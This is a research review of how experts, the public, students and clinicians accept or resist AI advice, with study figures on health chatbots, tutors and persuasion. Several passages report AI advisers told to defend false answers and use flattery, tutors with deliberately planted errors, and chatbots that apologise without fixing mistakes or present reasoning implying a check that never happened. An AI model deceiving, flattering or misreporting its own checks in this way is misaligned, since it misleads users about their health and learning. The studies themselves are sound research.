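A reader with a prior opinion can compare it with the AI's answer, but how much this helps depends on whether the opinion is right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that Jussupow and colleagues found experienced radiologists more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Those who dismissed the advice were more likely to end up wrong. Incorrect advice misled novices more easily. The physicians in the dermatology study also had prior opinions, but nearly nine in ten of their first diagnoses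 were wrong.

The effect depends on how strongly readers hold an opinion as well as on what the opinion is. Cohen and colleagues found that confident students were reluctant to switch. This reluctance protects readers whose confidence is justified but harms overconfident ones.

Readers can partly make up for missing knowledge if they have a way to check the AI's explanation. They can test its argument about an LSAT question without legal training, because the question contains everything they need. But a photograph of a mole is not enough to rule out cancer, so studying it more closely may only make a reader more convinced of the AI's answer.

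In some tasks, even checking the AI's answer takes skill. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of machine learning, where it is hard to predict how a change in a model's settings will affect its results. The paper argues that novices often cannot ask good questions, pick out the relevant parts of a reply or verify it accurately. A novice may be able to run the code the AI suggests but not know whether a slightly better score means the advice was sound.

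Experiments with photographs understate doctors' advantage. A doctor in a clinic can examine the skin, ask how long a mark has been there, refer the patient to a dermatologist or order a biopsy. Xu and colleagues asked physicians whether they would refer the patient or want a biopsy, but accuracy scores count only the diagnosis. A physician who named the wrong disease but ordered the right test might do the patient no harm.

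### AI literacy and confidence in one's own skill

People who understand AI may know that a chatbot's description of its own reasoning can be false, or that its stated confidence may not match its accuracy. This knowledge could make them harder to mislead, but they can't use it to judge whether a particular mole is cancerous, and it may make them overestimate how well they are using the system.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to answer 20 LSAT logic questions. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

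*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes two experiments with about 500 people. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Someone can know how a language model predicts the next word without having the habit of checking its answers. However, the experiments measured how well people judged their own scores, and a person can overestimate their score without accepting more wrong answers than others.

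Questionnaires may also measure how competent people feel rather than how they behave. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they used a language model during a science task or how well they did on the task. A workshop on AI changed their behaviour more clearly than their ratings. The finding by Fernandes and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out that practical training in questioning an AI's answers could help.

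A technical background may also change how people perceive an explanation. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which predates today's chatbots, reported hints from a case study that people familiar with computing differed from others in how understandable they found a system's explanations and how much confidence the explanations gave them. The paper left the question to future research and proposed showing the same explanation to engineers and lay users. It did not establish which group judged explanations better.

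People who are confident in their own skill can seem like experts even when they know no more than others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* therefore separates perceived expertise from professional credentials. It notes that people who consider themselves experts tend to discount good AI advice, while novices tend to follow bad advice.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public and gave both groups a short lesson on how to praise students effectively. Participants then judged whether tutors' remarks to students were good examples of praise. GPT-4 supplied answers, 80% of which were right. Some answers came with written reasoning or with the relevant words highlighted.

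Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the public 71.4%, so the tutors' training gave them no measurable advantage on the task. They still followed the AI less than the public did. The table shows the share of judgements each group got wrong. The first row covers comparable remarks that participants judged without AI.

| Support | AI wrong: tutors' errors | AI wrong: public's errors | AI right: tutors' errors | AI right: public's errors |
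|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Answer only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Answer with highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Answer with written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |

When participants saw only the AI's answer, the tutors rejected more of its wrong answers than the public did, but also more of its right ones. The two groups were about equally good at the task, so the tutors' confidence in their own judgement is a better explanation than their knowledge. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure that confidence, and the groups differed in other ways, such as average age (22 for the tutors and 39 for the public).

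Written reasoning removed much of the tutors' resistance to the AI's wrong answers. Their error rate on those answers rose from 66.0% to 75.0% and was no longer clearly different from the public's. Each person saw only four wrong answers with each kind of support, so the exact figures are uncertain. But across both groups, written reasoning clearly increased errors when the AI was wrong and reduced them when it was right, while highlighting did neither.

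The tutors' independence lowered their overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. When shown only the AI's answer, without an explanation, tutors were right 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the public. If both groups had kept the same habits with a worse AI, the tutors would have been more accurate than the public once the AI's accuracy fell below about 57%.

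## The general public: unfamiliar questions and little feedback

People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so most users are laypeople on the subject they ask about, even if they are experts in another, like a doctor asking about a tenancy agreement. At work or in class, a later check often reveals the mistake, such as a laboratory test on a mole or a teacher's marking of an essay. A person at home has no colleague or teacher to question the reply, and may never learn whether it was right.

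### Health questions and who checks the answers

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. These summaries reach people who never chose to ask an AI system anything.

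In June, Pew asked another 3,488 adults about health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A wrong answer about whether to see a doctor is especially risky, because the user may skip the appointment at which the doctor would have corrected it.

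Nearly all of these users (95%) found the information at least somewhat helpful. But in an April Pew survey summarised by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots' health information as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found chatbots very convenient. A Gallup poll cited by PBS found that recent users were evenly divided between trusting the information, distrusting it and doing neither.

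These doubts do not seem to make people check. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that most people who use AI or social media for health information feel able to tell true information from false, and suggests this may be why few of them verify it. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* cites another KFF poll, in which about 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a health professional. Many of their questions were probably too minor to need a doctor, so the 42% does not measure how many people were harmed. But DHInsights (2026) reports, from two polls in late 2025, that one in seven patients avoided a clinical visit after using AI.

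Events can also give people misleading feedback. If someone reads in a chatbot's answer that a new soap caused their rash, and the rash clears up, they will probably think the answer was right, although many rashes clear up on their own.

### What people learn from an assistant's record

Jones and colleagues tested in four experiments whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The instructions warned them that the adviser might not always be correct.

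The researchers told the AI advisers which answer to defend and allowed them to make false claims. Over the first four questions, each adviser was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer. The participant's answer to that question was always correct in the third experiment and correct about half the time in the others.

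The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question. "Feedback" means they saw the correct answer after each question.

| Participants and adviser | Feedback | Average confidence in own answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: students, AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: students, AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
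| Experiment 3: students, AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: students, AI | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4: online adults, AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: online adults, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, students followed the AI much less often if it had been wrong before, but its record made no clear difference without feedback. In the second experiment, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times.

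Feedback did not protect students who were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, students who had just seen the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer, though Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance. When students were sure and right, the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 21% of those who had received feedback, which was not clearly more than chance.

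Trust was high from the start, although the researchers had expected people to begin wary and come to trust a good assistant. On the first question of the fourth experiment, AI advice persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advice. People therefore need evidence of errors to lower their trust, and someone using a chatbot at home may not get any.

Participants caught some errors on their own. In the third experiment, the AI persuaded students who talked to it without feedback in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet students who had faced only false arguments were no warier on the fifth question. They seem to have resisted particular claims without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

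Confidence also mattered across the four experiments. People who were 50% sure of their own answer were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. For people who were 90% sure, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. But participants were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People tend to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, so they will often lack the protection of high confidence.

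These persuasion rates do not apply directly to ordinary use. A chatbot without such instructions would usually defend the right answer and often agree with the user. Nobody was paid for accuracy, and each participant had only five short conversations. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. The fourth recruited adults online, with an average age of 37, but all of them received feedback. The evidence that people fail to adjust without feedback therefore comes only from students.

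### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues made participants choose one of two options, but in ordinary life people can leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that choice with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

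The share of "I don't know" responses fell in every experiment, with the largest drop from 44% to 3% and the smallest from 17% to 1%. In the three experiments that reported accuracy, people who were not paid for right answers got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured it, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The unpaid groups in the fourth of the five experiments show where the extra wrong answers came from. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

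| Response | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Wrong | 40.5% | 87.8% |
| "I don't know" | 31.7% | 1.7% |

Wrong answers rose by about 47 percentage points, with about 30 points coming from fewer "I don't know" responses and 17 from fewer right answers. The advice therefore misled some people who would otherwise have answered correctly, as well as some who would have said they didn't know.

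Most participants seem to have copied the advice. In four of the experiments, the advice came from 18 prepared replies, at most two of which were correct. One gave the turtle's colour as green, which the researchers accepted. The other described a white football shirt with blue trim, when the answer "white" would have earned a mark. Someone who copied every reply would have been right 6 or 11% of the time, depending on how the researchers marked the shirt. The unpaid groups with AI were right 7 to 11% of the time.

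The experiments cannot show how much of this effect came from the advice and how much from the explanation, because no group saw an answer alone. The replies were one or two sentences long and contained more invented detail than argument. One said that a character drove a 2007 Fiat 500 and called the car "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature". Another said only that the turtle was yellow with black patterns on its shell. Even the more elaborate replies gave hardly any reasons, so the answer itself probably accounted for most of the effect.

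In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students saw something close to a bare answer, a single line claiming that one option was correct. Of these students, 17% gave up a right answer they were sure of, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the assistant. But a conversation contains more than explanation. The assistant can also reply to objections and flatter the user, and flattery in its opening message was the tactic most closely associated with changing students' minds. A bare answer may be enough when people have no view of their own, as with most of the film questions, while changing a firm view may take an argument.

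Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, participants with AI who played for money asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for those who didn't play for money. They were also right more often (16% of the time) and declined more often (8%), but people playing for money without AI declined 41% of the time. By these figures, the average participant playing for money would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

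Participants could not know that the advice was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues are too quick to conclude from its error rate that this reliance cannot have been sensible delegation. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on one but were often right on the others. A person used to such systems has some reason to expect a correct answer, and with a good system, fewer "I don't know" responses could mean more correct ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test advice that was usually correct, so their results show how far people will follow an unreliable system, but not that consulting AI is a mistake in general.

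In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, and "I don't know" responses still fell from 35% to 1%. AI summaries in search results also appear automatically, although a search page includes links to other sources.

### When good advice does not reach the user

People can also fail to get the right answer from a system capable of giving it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

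When the models received the full written scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one only 66 to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Participants then included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups were about equally bad at choosing what to do, and were correct about 43% of the time overall.

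Some of the knowledge was lost because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the participant added more later. A doctor would have asked for the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and a written-up case the "preformulation gap". It cites an older study in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, so they may leave out an important one unless the model asks.

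Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Each saw only their own reply and had no reason to suspect that someone else had received different advice.

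Persuasion played some part. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But persuasion cannot explain why so many people failed to report a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. A more convincing explanation of the right diagnosis might have helped them. Fixing this problem can therefore conflict with reducing overreliance. A system that gave one firm diagnosis would help users who cannot choose from a list, but it would do more harm whenever that diagnosis was wrong.

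All three models date from 2024, and the participants were not ill or frightened. Newer models may ask better questions, which would help when users leave out symptoms. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will lead users to make better decisions.

A wrong answer can also do harm without persuasive reasoning. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 960 responses to cases written by clinicians. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. A person who follows that advice may reach hospital too late, whether or not the tool gave reasons for it.

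Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test resembled an exam rather than normal chatbot use, because it forced the tool to pick one of four lettered options and prevented it from asking questions. The 52% may therefore be a poor estimate of how often the tool fails in practice. But ordinary conversation is not necessarily safer. The models that Bean and colleagues tested did worse when talking with real people than when given a complete written case.

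### Older adults, schooling and second languages

Some of the groups that might seem most at risk use chatbots least. Gottfried and colleagues found that 23% of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 17% of the older group and 44% of the younger group used them for health, as did 23% of people with no education beyond high school and 44% of college graduates.

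Only 6% of people aged 65 and over were very or extremely confident about using a chatbot, compared with about three in ten of those under 30. Much of that gap exists because most older people do not use chatbots. Among chatbot users, the shares are roughly 26% and 45%.

Younger and poorer users may have less chance of finding out that an answer was wrong. KFF found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to have used AI for health advice without following up with a doctor. Both younger and lower-income adults more often said they had turned to AI because they could not afford care or had trouble getting it. A chatbot's suggestion to see a doctor is harder for them to follow, and if they don't see one, they miss a chance to have the chatbot's answer corrected.

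These surveys show who uses chatbots, but evidence on who is most easily misled by them is limited. Bean and colleagues built groups that resembled the UK population and recorded participants' schooling and fluency in English, but they designed the study to compare sources of help. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people with and without AI. Neither experiment was designed to test whether age or education makes people easier to mislead, and anyone recruited online is already comfortable with a computer.

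The effect on people using a second language is even harder to assess. Jones and colleagues included only native English speakers in their fourth experiment, and Bean and colleagues required everyone to speak English. Readers with limited English might miss the difference between "possibly" and "probably", or describe their symptoms less completely. They might also read more slowly and notice more. These are hypotheses that still need to be tested.

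Jones and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in their score on that trait, but feedback made a much larger difference.

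## Students: wrong lessons and a false sense of understanding

Unlike a person who needs one good answer about a mole, a student needs to be able to answer the next question without the chatbot, so the explanation matters more than the answer. If the explanation contains a wrong rule, the student may apply it to every later problem of the same kind. Even a correct explanation can mislead, because a student can follow a clear argument and feel they have learned it when they could not reproduce it.

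### How an error becomes a belief

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on statistics exams and found some errors much easier to notice than others. In one case, the feedback mentioned birds and fishes when the question was about owning dogs or cats. A student would notice that and lose a little time. In eight other cases, the feedback confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order (such as exam grades), with a nominal one, whose categories do not (such as eye colour). A student who is just learning the distinction has no way to notice this mistake and may later choose the wrong method for real data. The paper assumes that such errors do more lasting harm.

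An AI tutor can also leave an existing misconception in place. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front because the question contains negatives. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3.

Imran and Bulathwela tested several models on pupils' written reasoning from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, detected 84% of the misconceptions behind right answers. But such cases made up only about 2% of the data, and the model raised roughly four false alarms for every real misconception it found. Pupils can learn something wrong when a model praises an answer based on a bad rule or casts doubt on a good rule.

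### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether learners notice a tutor's errors. Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from Li's university, gives the main figures. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could also use an online textbook and search engines while working through practice problems. Every reply had a button for reporting mistakes, and participants earned a small bonus for using it correctly.

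On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. The study was quasi-experimental, so the researchers did not fully control who was in which group, but other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

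Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, though the low scores suggest that most did not notice. The scores come from practice problems that learners solved with the chatbot available, so they show that learners used the wrong information, but not whether they still believed it a week later.

Learners who knew less about statistics lost more accuracy when the chatbot made errors. One reason was that some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That habit works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and participants who trusted it less correctly reported more errors.

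Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were also less likely to report errors. Little other evidence exists on whether chatbots mislead people more easily in a second language. Women's accuracy fell more than men's, and the release gives no reason. Li suggests that teachers introduce such a chatbot only after students have learned the basics, but the study did not test this.

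In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot worded its replies. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. One possible reason is that learners who stop using the chatbot also lose its correct explanations.

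### What students make of the errors they notice

When students describe AI errors, they mostly mention invented citations and facts. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggests that these may simply be the errors students find easiest to detect. Anyone can search for an article and discover that it doesn't exist, but a wrong explanation of an ordinal variable looks much like a right one. The paper also warns that when a student objects, a chatbot may apologise and change its answer without resolving the error, so the student believes that it has corrected itself.

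Students can also notice a mistake but treat it as unimportant. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 computing students practised describing short pieces of Python code in plain English. Each student worked with two tutors by text chat, one supposedly human and the other supposedly AI, but the same researcher played both. The researcher made some unplanned mistakes, such as marking a correct answer wrong. Students thought less of a tutor after noticing a mistake, but usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor had corrected it.

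One student described a program's effect backwards, and the "AI" tutor accepted the description. The student noticed the error only after the tutor showed some model answers, and blamed the tutor's mistake on AI not remembering much. Another student excused the "human" tutor with "We humans make mistakes." Vu and colleagues found no consistent difference between students' reactions to the two tutors. Excusing a mistake as a lapse may be fair, but it gives a student little reason to recheck the tutor's other feedback.

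Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, studied 115 children, aged about 8 to 18, who built their own chatbots in workshops. If a child's instructions were vague, a hidden program rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. One middle school pupil, after seeing many errors, added a rule to always double-check information. The pupil concluded that the rule had worked because the chatbot's displayed reasoning included the words "double check the information".

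The pupil had taken the AI's explanation of its own answer as proof that a check had happened. The replies may have improved, but the hidden program stopped planting errors once a child's instructions were clear enough, so adding almost any specific rule could have had the same effect.

Primary and middle school children set their chatbots to sound more confident than high school students did (2.68 and 2.62 against 2.29, on a scale from 1 to 3). Some middle school pupils built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose. One pupil called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to be wrong, because each did what it was meant to do. Each age group attended a different kind of workshop, so Ozturk and colleagues do not attribute these differences to age alone. Their study of how children designed and judged chatbots also does not show what share of the planted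 errors a child would notice.

### How often classroom chatbots are wrong

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 900 conversations between users, mainly students, and 35 chatbots set up by teachers in higher education. It used a language model, calibrated against human judgements, to look for 29 kinds of failure, and found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. If the risk were the same each time, a student who had ten conversations would have about a 65% chance of encountering incorrect content at least once.

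In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required. This can affect learning if, for example, the teacher wants students to attempt a problem first but the chatbot begins with a full explanation, so the student reads the solution instead of working it out. The figure may not apply to other courses, because five chatbots accounted for more than half of the conversations. It also does not cover school pupils, since all the users were adults.

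### When a correct explanation teaches little

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether explanations without planted errors help people learn. They recruited 400 US adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem. These participants were beginners, but not enrolled students. Each attempted three practice problems, such as writing an equation for a rectangular yard enclosed by 500 feet of fence with a 10-foot gap for a gate. The correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

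After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a general explanation of it, and a third read an additional explanation of their own mistake, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the fourth group, the same model acted as a Socratic tutor, asking questions to guide people towards the answer. All participants then took a five-question test.

The three groups that received explanations or tutoring did not score reliably higher than the group that saw only the correct equation (p = .094 on the three questions that resembled the practice problems). But they rated the feedback as more helpful, by 0.45 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's results vary), and felt better prepared for the test, by 0.33 SD. On the practice-like questions, 0.24 SD was about 9 percentage points. Explaining a person's own mistake had no clear advantage over the general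 explanation.

These comparisons combine the Socratic tutoring with the written explanations. The published results allow a rough separation:

Effect of written explanations = combined effect − (advantage of Socratic tutoring over written explanations ÷ 3)

| Outcome | Written explanations compared with the correct answer alone | Socratic tutoring compared with written explanations |
|---|---|---|
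| Score on practice-like questions | +0.11 SD | +0.24 SD |
| How well prepared people felt | +0.16 SD | +0.52 SD |
| How helpful they found the feedback | +0.34 SD | +0.34 SD |

In the first column, only the difference in helpfulness is too large to put down to chance. So people clearly liked the written explanations, but the evidence that they felt they had learned more from them is weaker than the combined figure suggests. Similarly, explanations made the master's students who solved visual puzzles for Cohen and colleagues more confident but no more accurate.

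Seeing the correct equation may have been enough because participants had just tried the problem themselves. They could compare the two equations and notice the missing "− 10". Asher and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to use a longer explanation. Earlier research has usually found that explanations help people learn, so the result may not hold for more advanced students or for subjects where students can learn less from the answer alone.

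### A "peer" that students knew could be wrong

In some trials, students have learned a good deal from imperfect AI tutors. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, recruited 165 undergraduates on an introductory physics course and analysed results for 141. The students took a test of common misconceptions about force and motion. For each question they got wrong, they explained their reasoning and then had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed the physics question, while the control group discussed a figure from the history of physics. The researchers presented the AI as a fallible peer that could answer up to 40% of the questions incorrectly.

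| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their physics mistakes | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed the history of physics | 51.5% | 62.7% |

The students who discussed their mistakes scored 10.5 points higher on the second test. Physics graduate students read all 822 of their conversations with the AI. Nearly 20% contained a statement that was definitely false, and in 11% the AI explained the main concept wrongly. Yet students did about equally well on the second test's matching question whether the AI's explanation had been clear or wrong. In 6% of the conversations, the student seemed to accept the explanation and learn the concept incorrectly.

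Weijers and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking through and discussing a concept matters more than the AI's accuracy. But the AI was more reliable in these conversations than in the tests that produced the 40% figure, where GPT-4o answered the questions unaided. For the conversations, the researchers gave it the correct answer and asked it to explain that answer. A student could therefore read a muddled explanation and still learn the right answer. In the fencing experiment, getting the right answer was nearly as useful as getting an explanation. The statistics chatbot, by contrast, gave learners false information about the topic they were practising.

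The control group learned which of their answers were wrong but did not discuss the physics. The trial is therefore good evidence that discussing mistakes with a mostly reliable AI is better than not discussing them. It cannot show whether the warning helped, because no group discussed the physics without being warned. The students also took the second test straight away, so the benefit may have faded later.

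A warning may help. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, cite research in which students who examined and corrected wrong solutions understood a topic better than those who studied only right ones. Those students knew the solutions were wrong, and a warning might put a chatbot's users in a similar frame of mind.

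Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised algebra with a program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. A message told everyone to read the hints carefully, and one group's message added that Maddox could make mistakes. The warned pupils asked for more hints than the others (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but made about as many errors and took about as long.

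The fox's hints were all correct, so the experiment could not show whether warned pupils catch more errors. Many pupils also missed the final test because classes were cancelled, and the paper reports no learning results. Oddly, pupils who had just learned that the fox could be wrong asked it for more help. Some may have used a second hint to check the first, while others may have become less sure of themselves.

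### Tutors who check every message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, the platform offered either a prepared hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

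| Support | Right on a second try at the same question | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils who had help from LearnLM did at least as well as those who had only a human tutor. Their 5.5-point lead on the next topic is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. In the same table, human tutoring was about 26 points better than a hint on the second try at the same question but only 4.5 points better on the next topic, so immediate success can greatly exaggerate learning. A pupil who has just corrected a mistake in a chat can easily overestimate how much they have learned.

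The human tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they later reviewed the drafts they had edited or replaced, they found five factual errors. That count leaves out any errors tutors missed and approved, but it still suggests LearnLM was rarely wrong in this setting. The model had good information to work from, including the question, the pupil's wrong answer and a description of the likely misconception.

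Correcting facts was therefore only a small part of the tutors' work. The most common reason for an edit (44.3%) was pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. No pupil used LearnLM without a tutor's supervision, so it is unknown how they would have done alone with it.

### Getting students to do the work

LearnLM had instructions to help pupils find their own mistakes, and the physics students had to explain their reasoning before the AI replied. This active work may have contributed to both results, but neither trial compared it with reading an explanation. In the fencing experiment, which did make that comparison, participants who used the Socratic tutor corrected 131 of their 206 wrong answers (64%) with its help, and they scored 9 points higher on the practice-like questions than those who had read explanations.

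That advantage was barely statistically significant (p = .048) and did not extend to the other two test questions. The tutoring took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the written explanations, so the extra time may account for some of the gain. The Socratic tutor raised people's sense of being prepared by 0.52 SD, about twice as much as it raised their scores, so active work can also leave people overestimating what they have learned.

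Students may avoid the work if the system lets them. Asher and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with an unrestricted chatbot learned less mathematics, because they often just asked it for answers. A version that gave hints instead of answers prevented the loss, but students who used it learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes.

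They also describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The median pupil used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about as much as with Khan Academy's exercises alone. Khanmigo waited for pupils to ask for help, which pupils who wrongly believe they have understood have no reason to do. The Socratic tutor in the fencing experiment, by contrast, responded to every wrong answer.

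## Clinicians and medical students: when expertise protects and when it does not

A doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind can use an AI system's explanation to test that diagnosis. Suppose a doctor suspects that a breathless patient has pneumonia, and the AI suggests heart failure because the patient's ankles are swollen. The doctor can examine the ankles, ask how long they have been swollen, and consider whether heart failure would explain the fever. Even a wrong explanation can be useful, because it gives the doctor a specific claim to check and another diagnosis to rule out.

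Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training for general practice in Germany. Fourteen used language models for ideas, such as diagnoses they had not considered, and nine used them to check an assessment they had already made. But a check can turn into a search for agreement. One trainee, who had usually thought about the case beforehand, said they "really just want it confirmed". Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, also describe an earlier study in which some physicians and pharmacists read explanations only to confirm their first judgement, and others skipped them.

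Seven of the German trainees thought that working alone makes it more tempting to accept an answer uncritically. They could phone a senior doctor in a hospital, but in a small practice they might ask a chatbot instead. One pointed out that a doctor needs a certain amount of knowledge to notice a mistake. Trainees usually compared answers with guidelines and other clinical sources, but some questioned the model about its own answer, as the New York lawyers did with the invented court cases. Three acknowledged a case in which an answer had strongly influenced them or risked doing so. The true number may be higher, because trainees may not have noticed every time an answer influenced them.

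### Time pressure, unfamiliar fields and seeing the AI first

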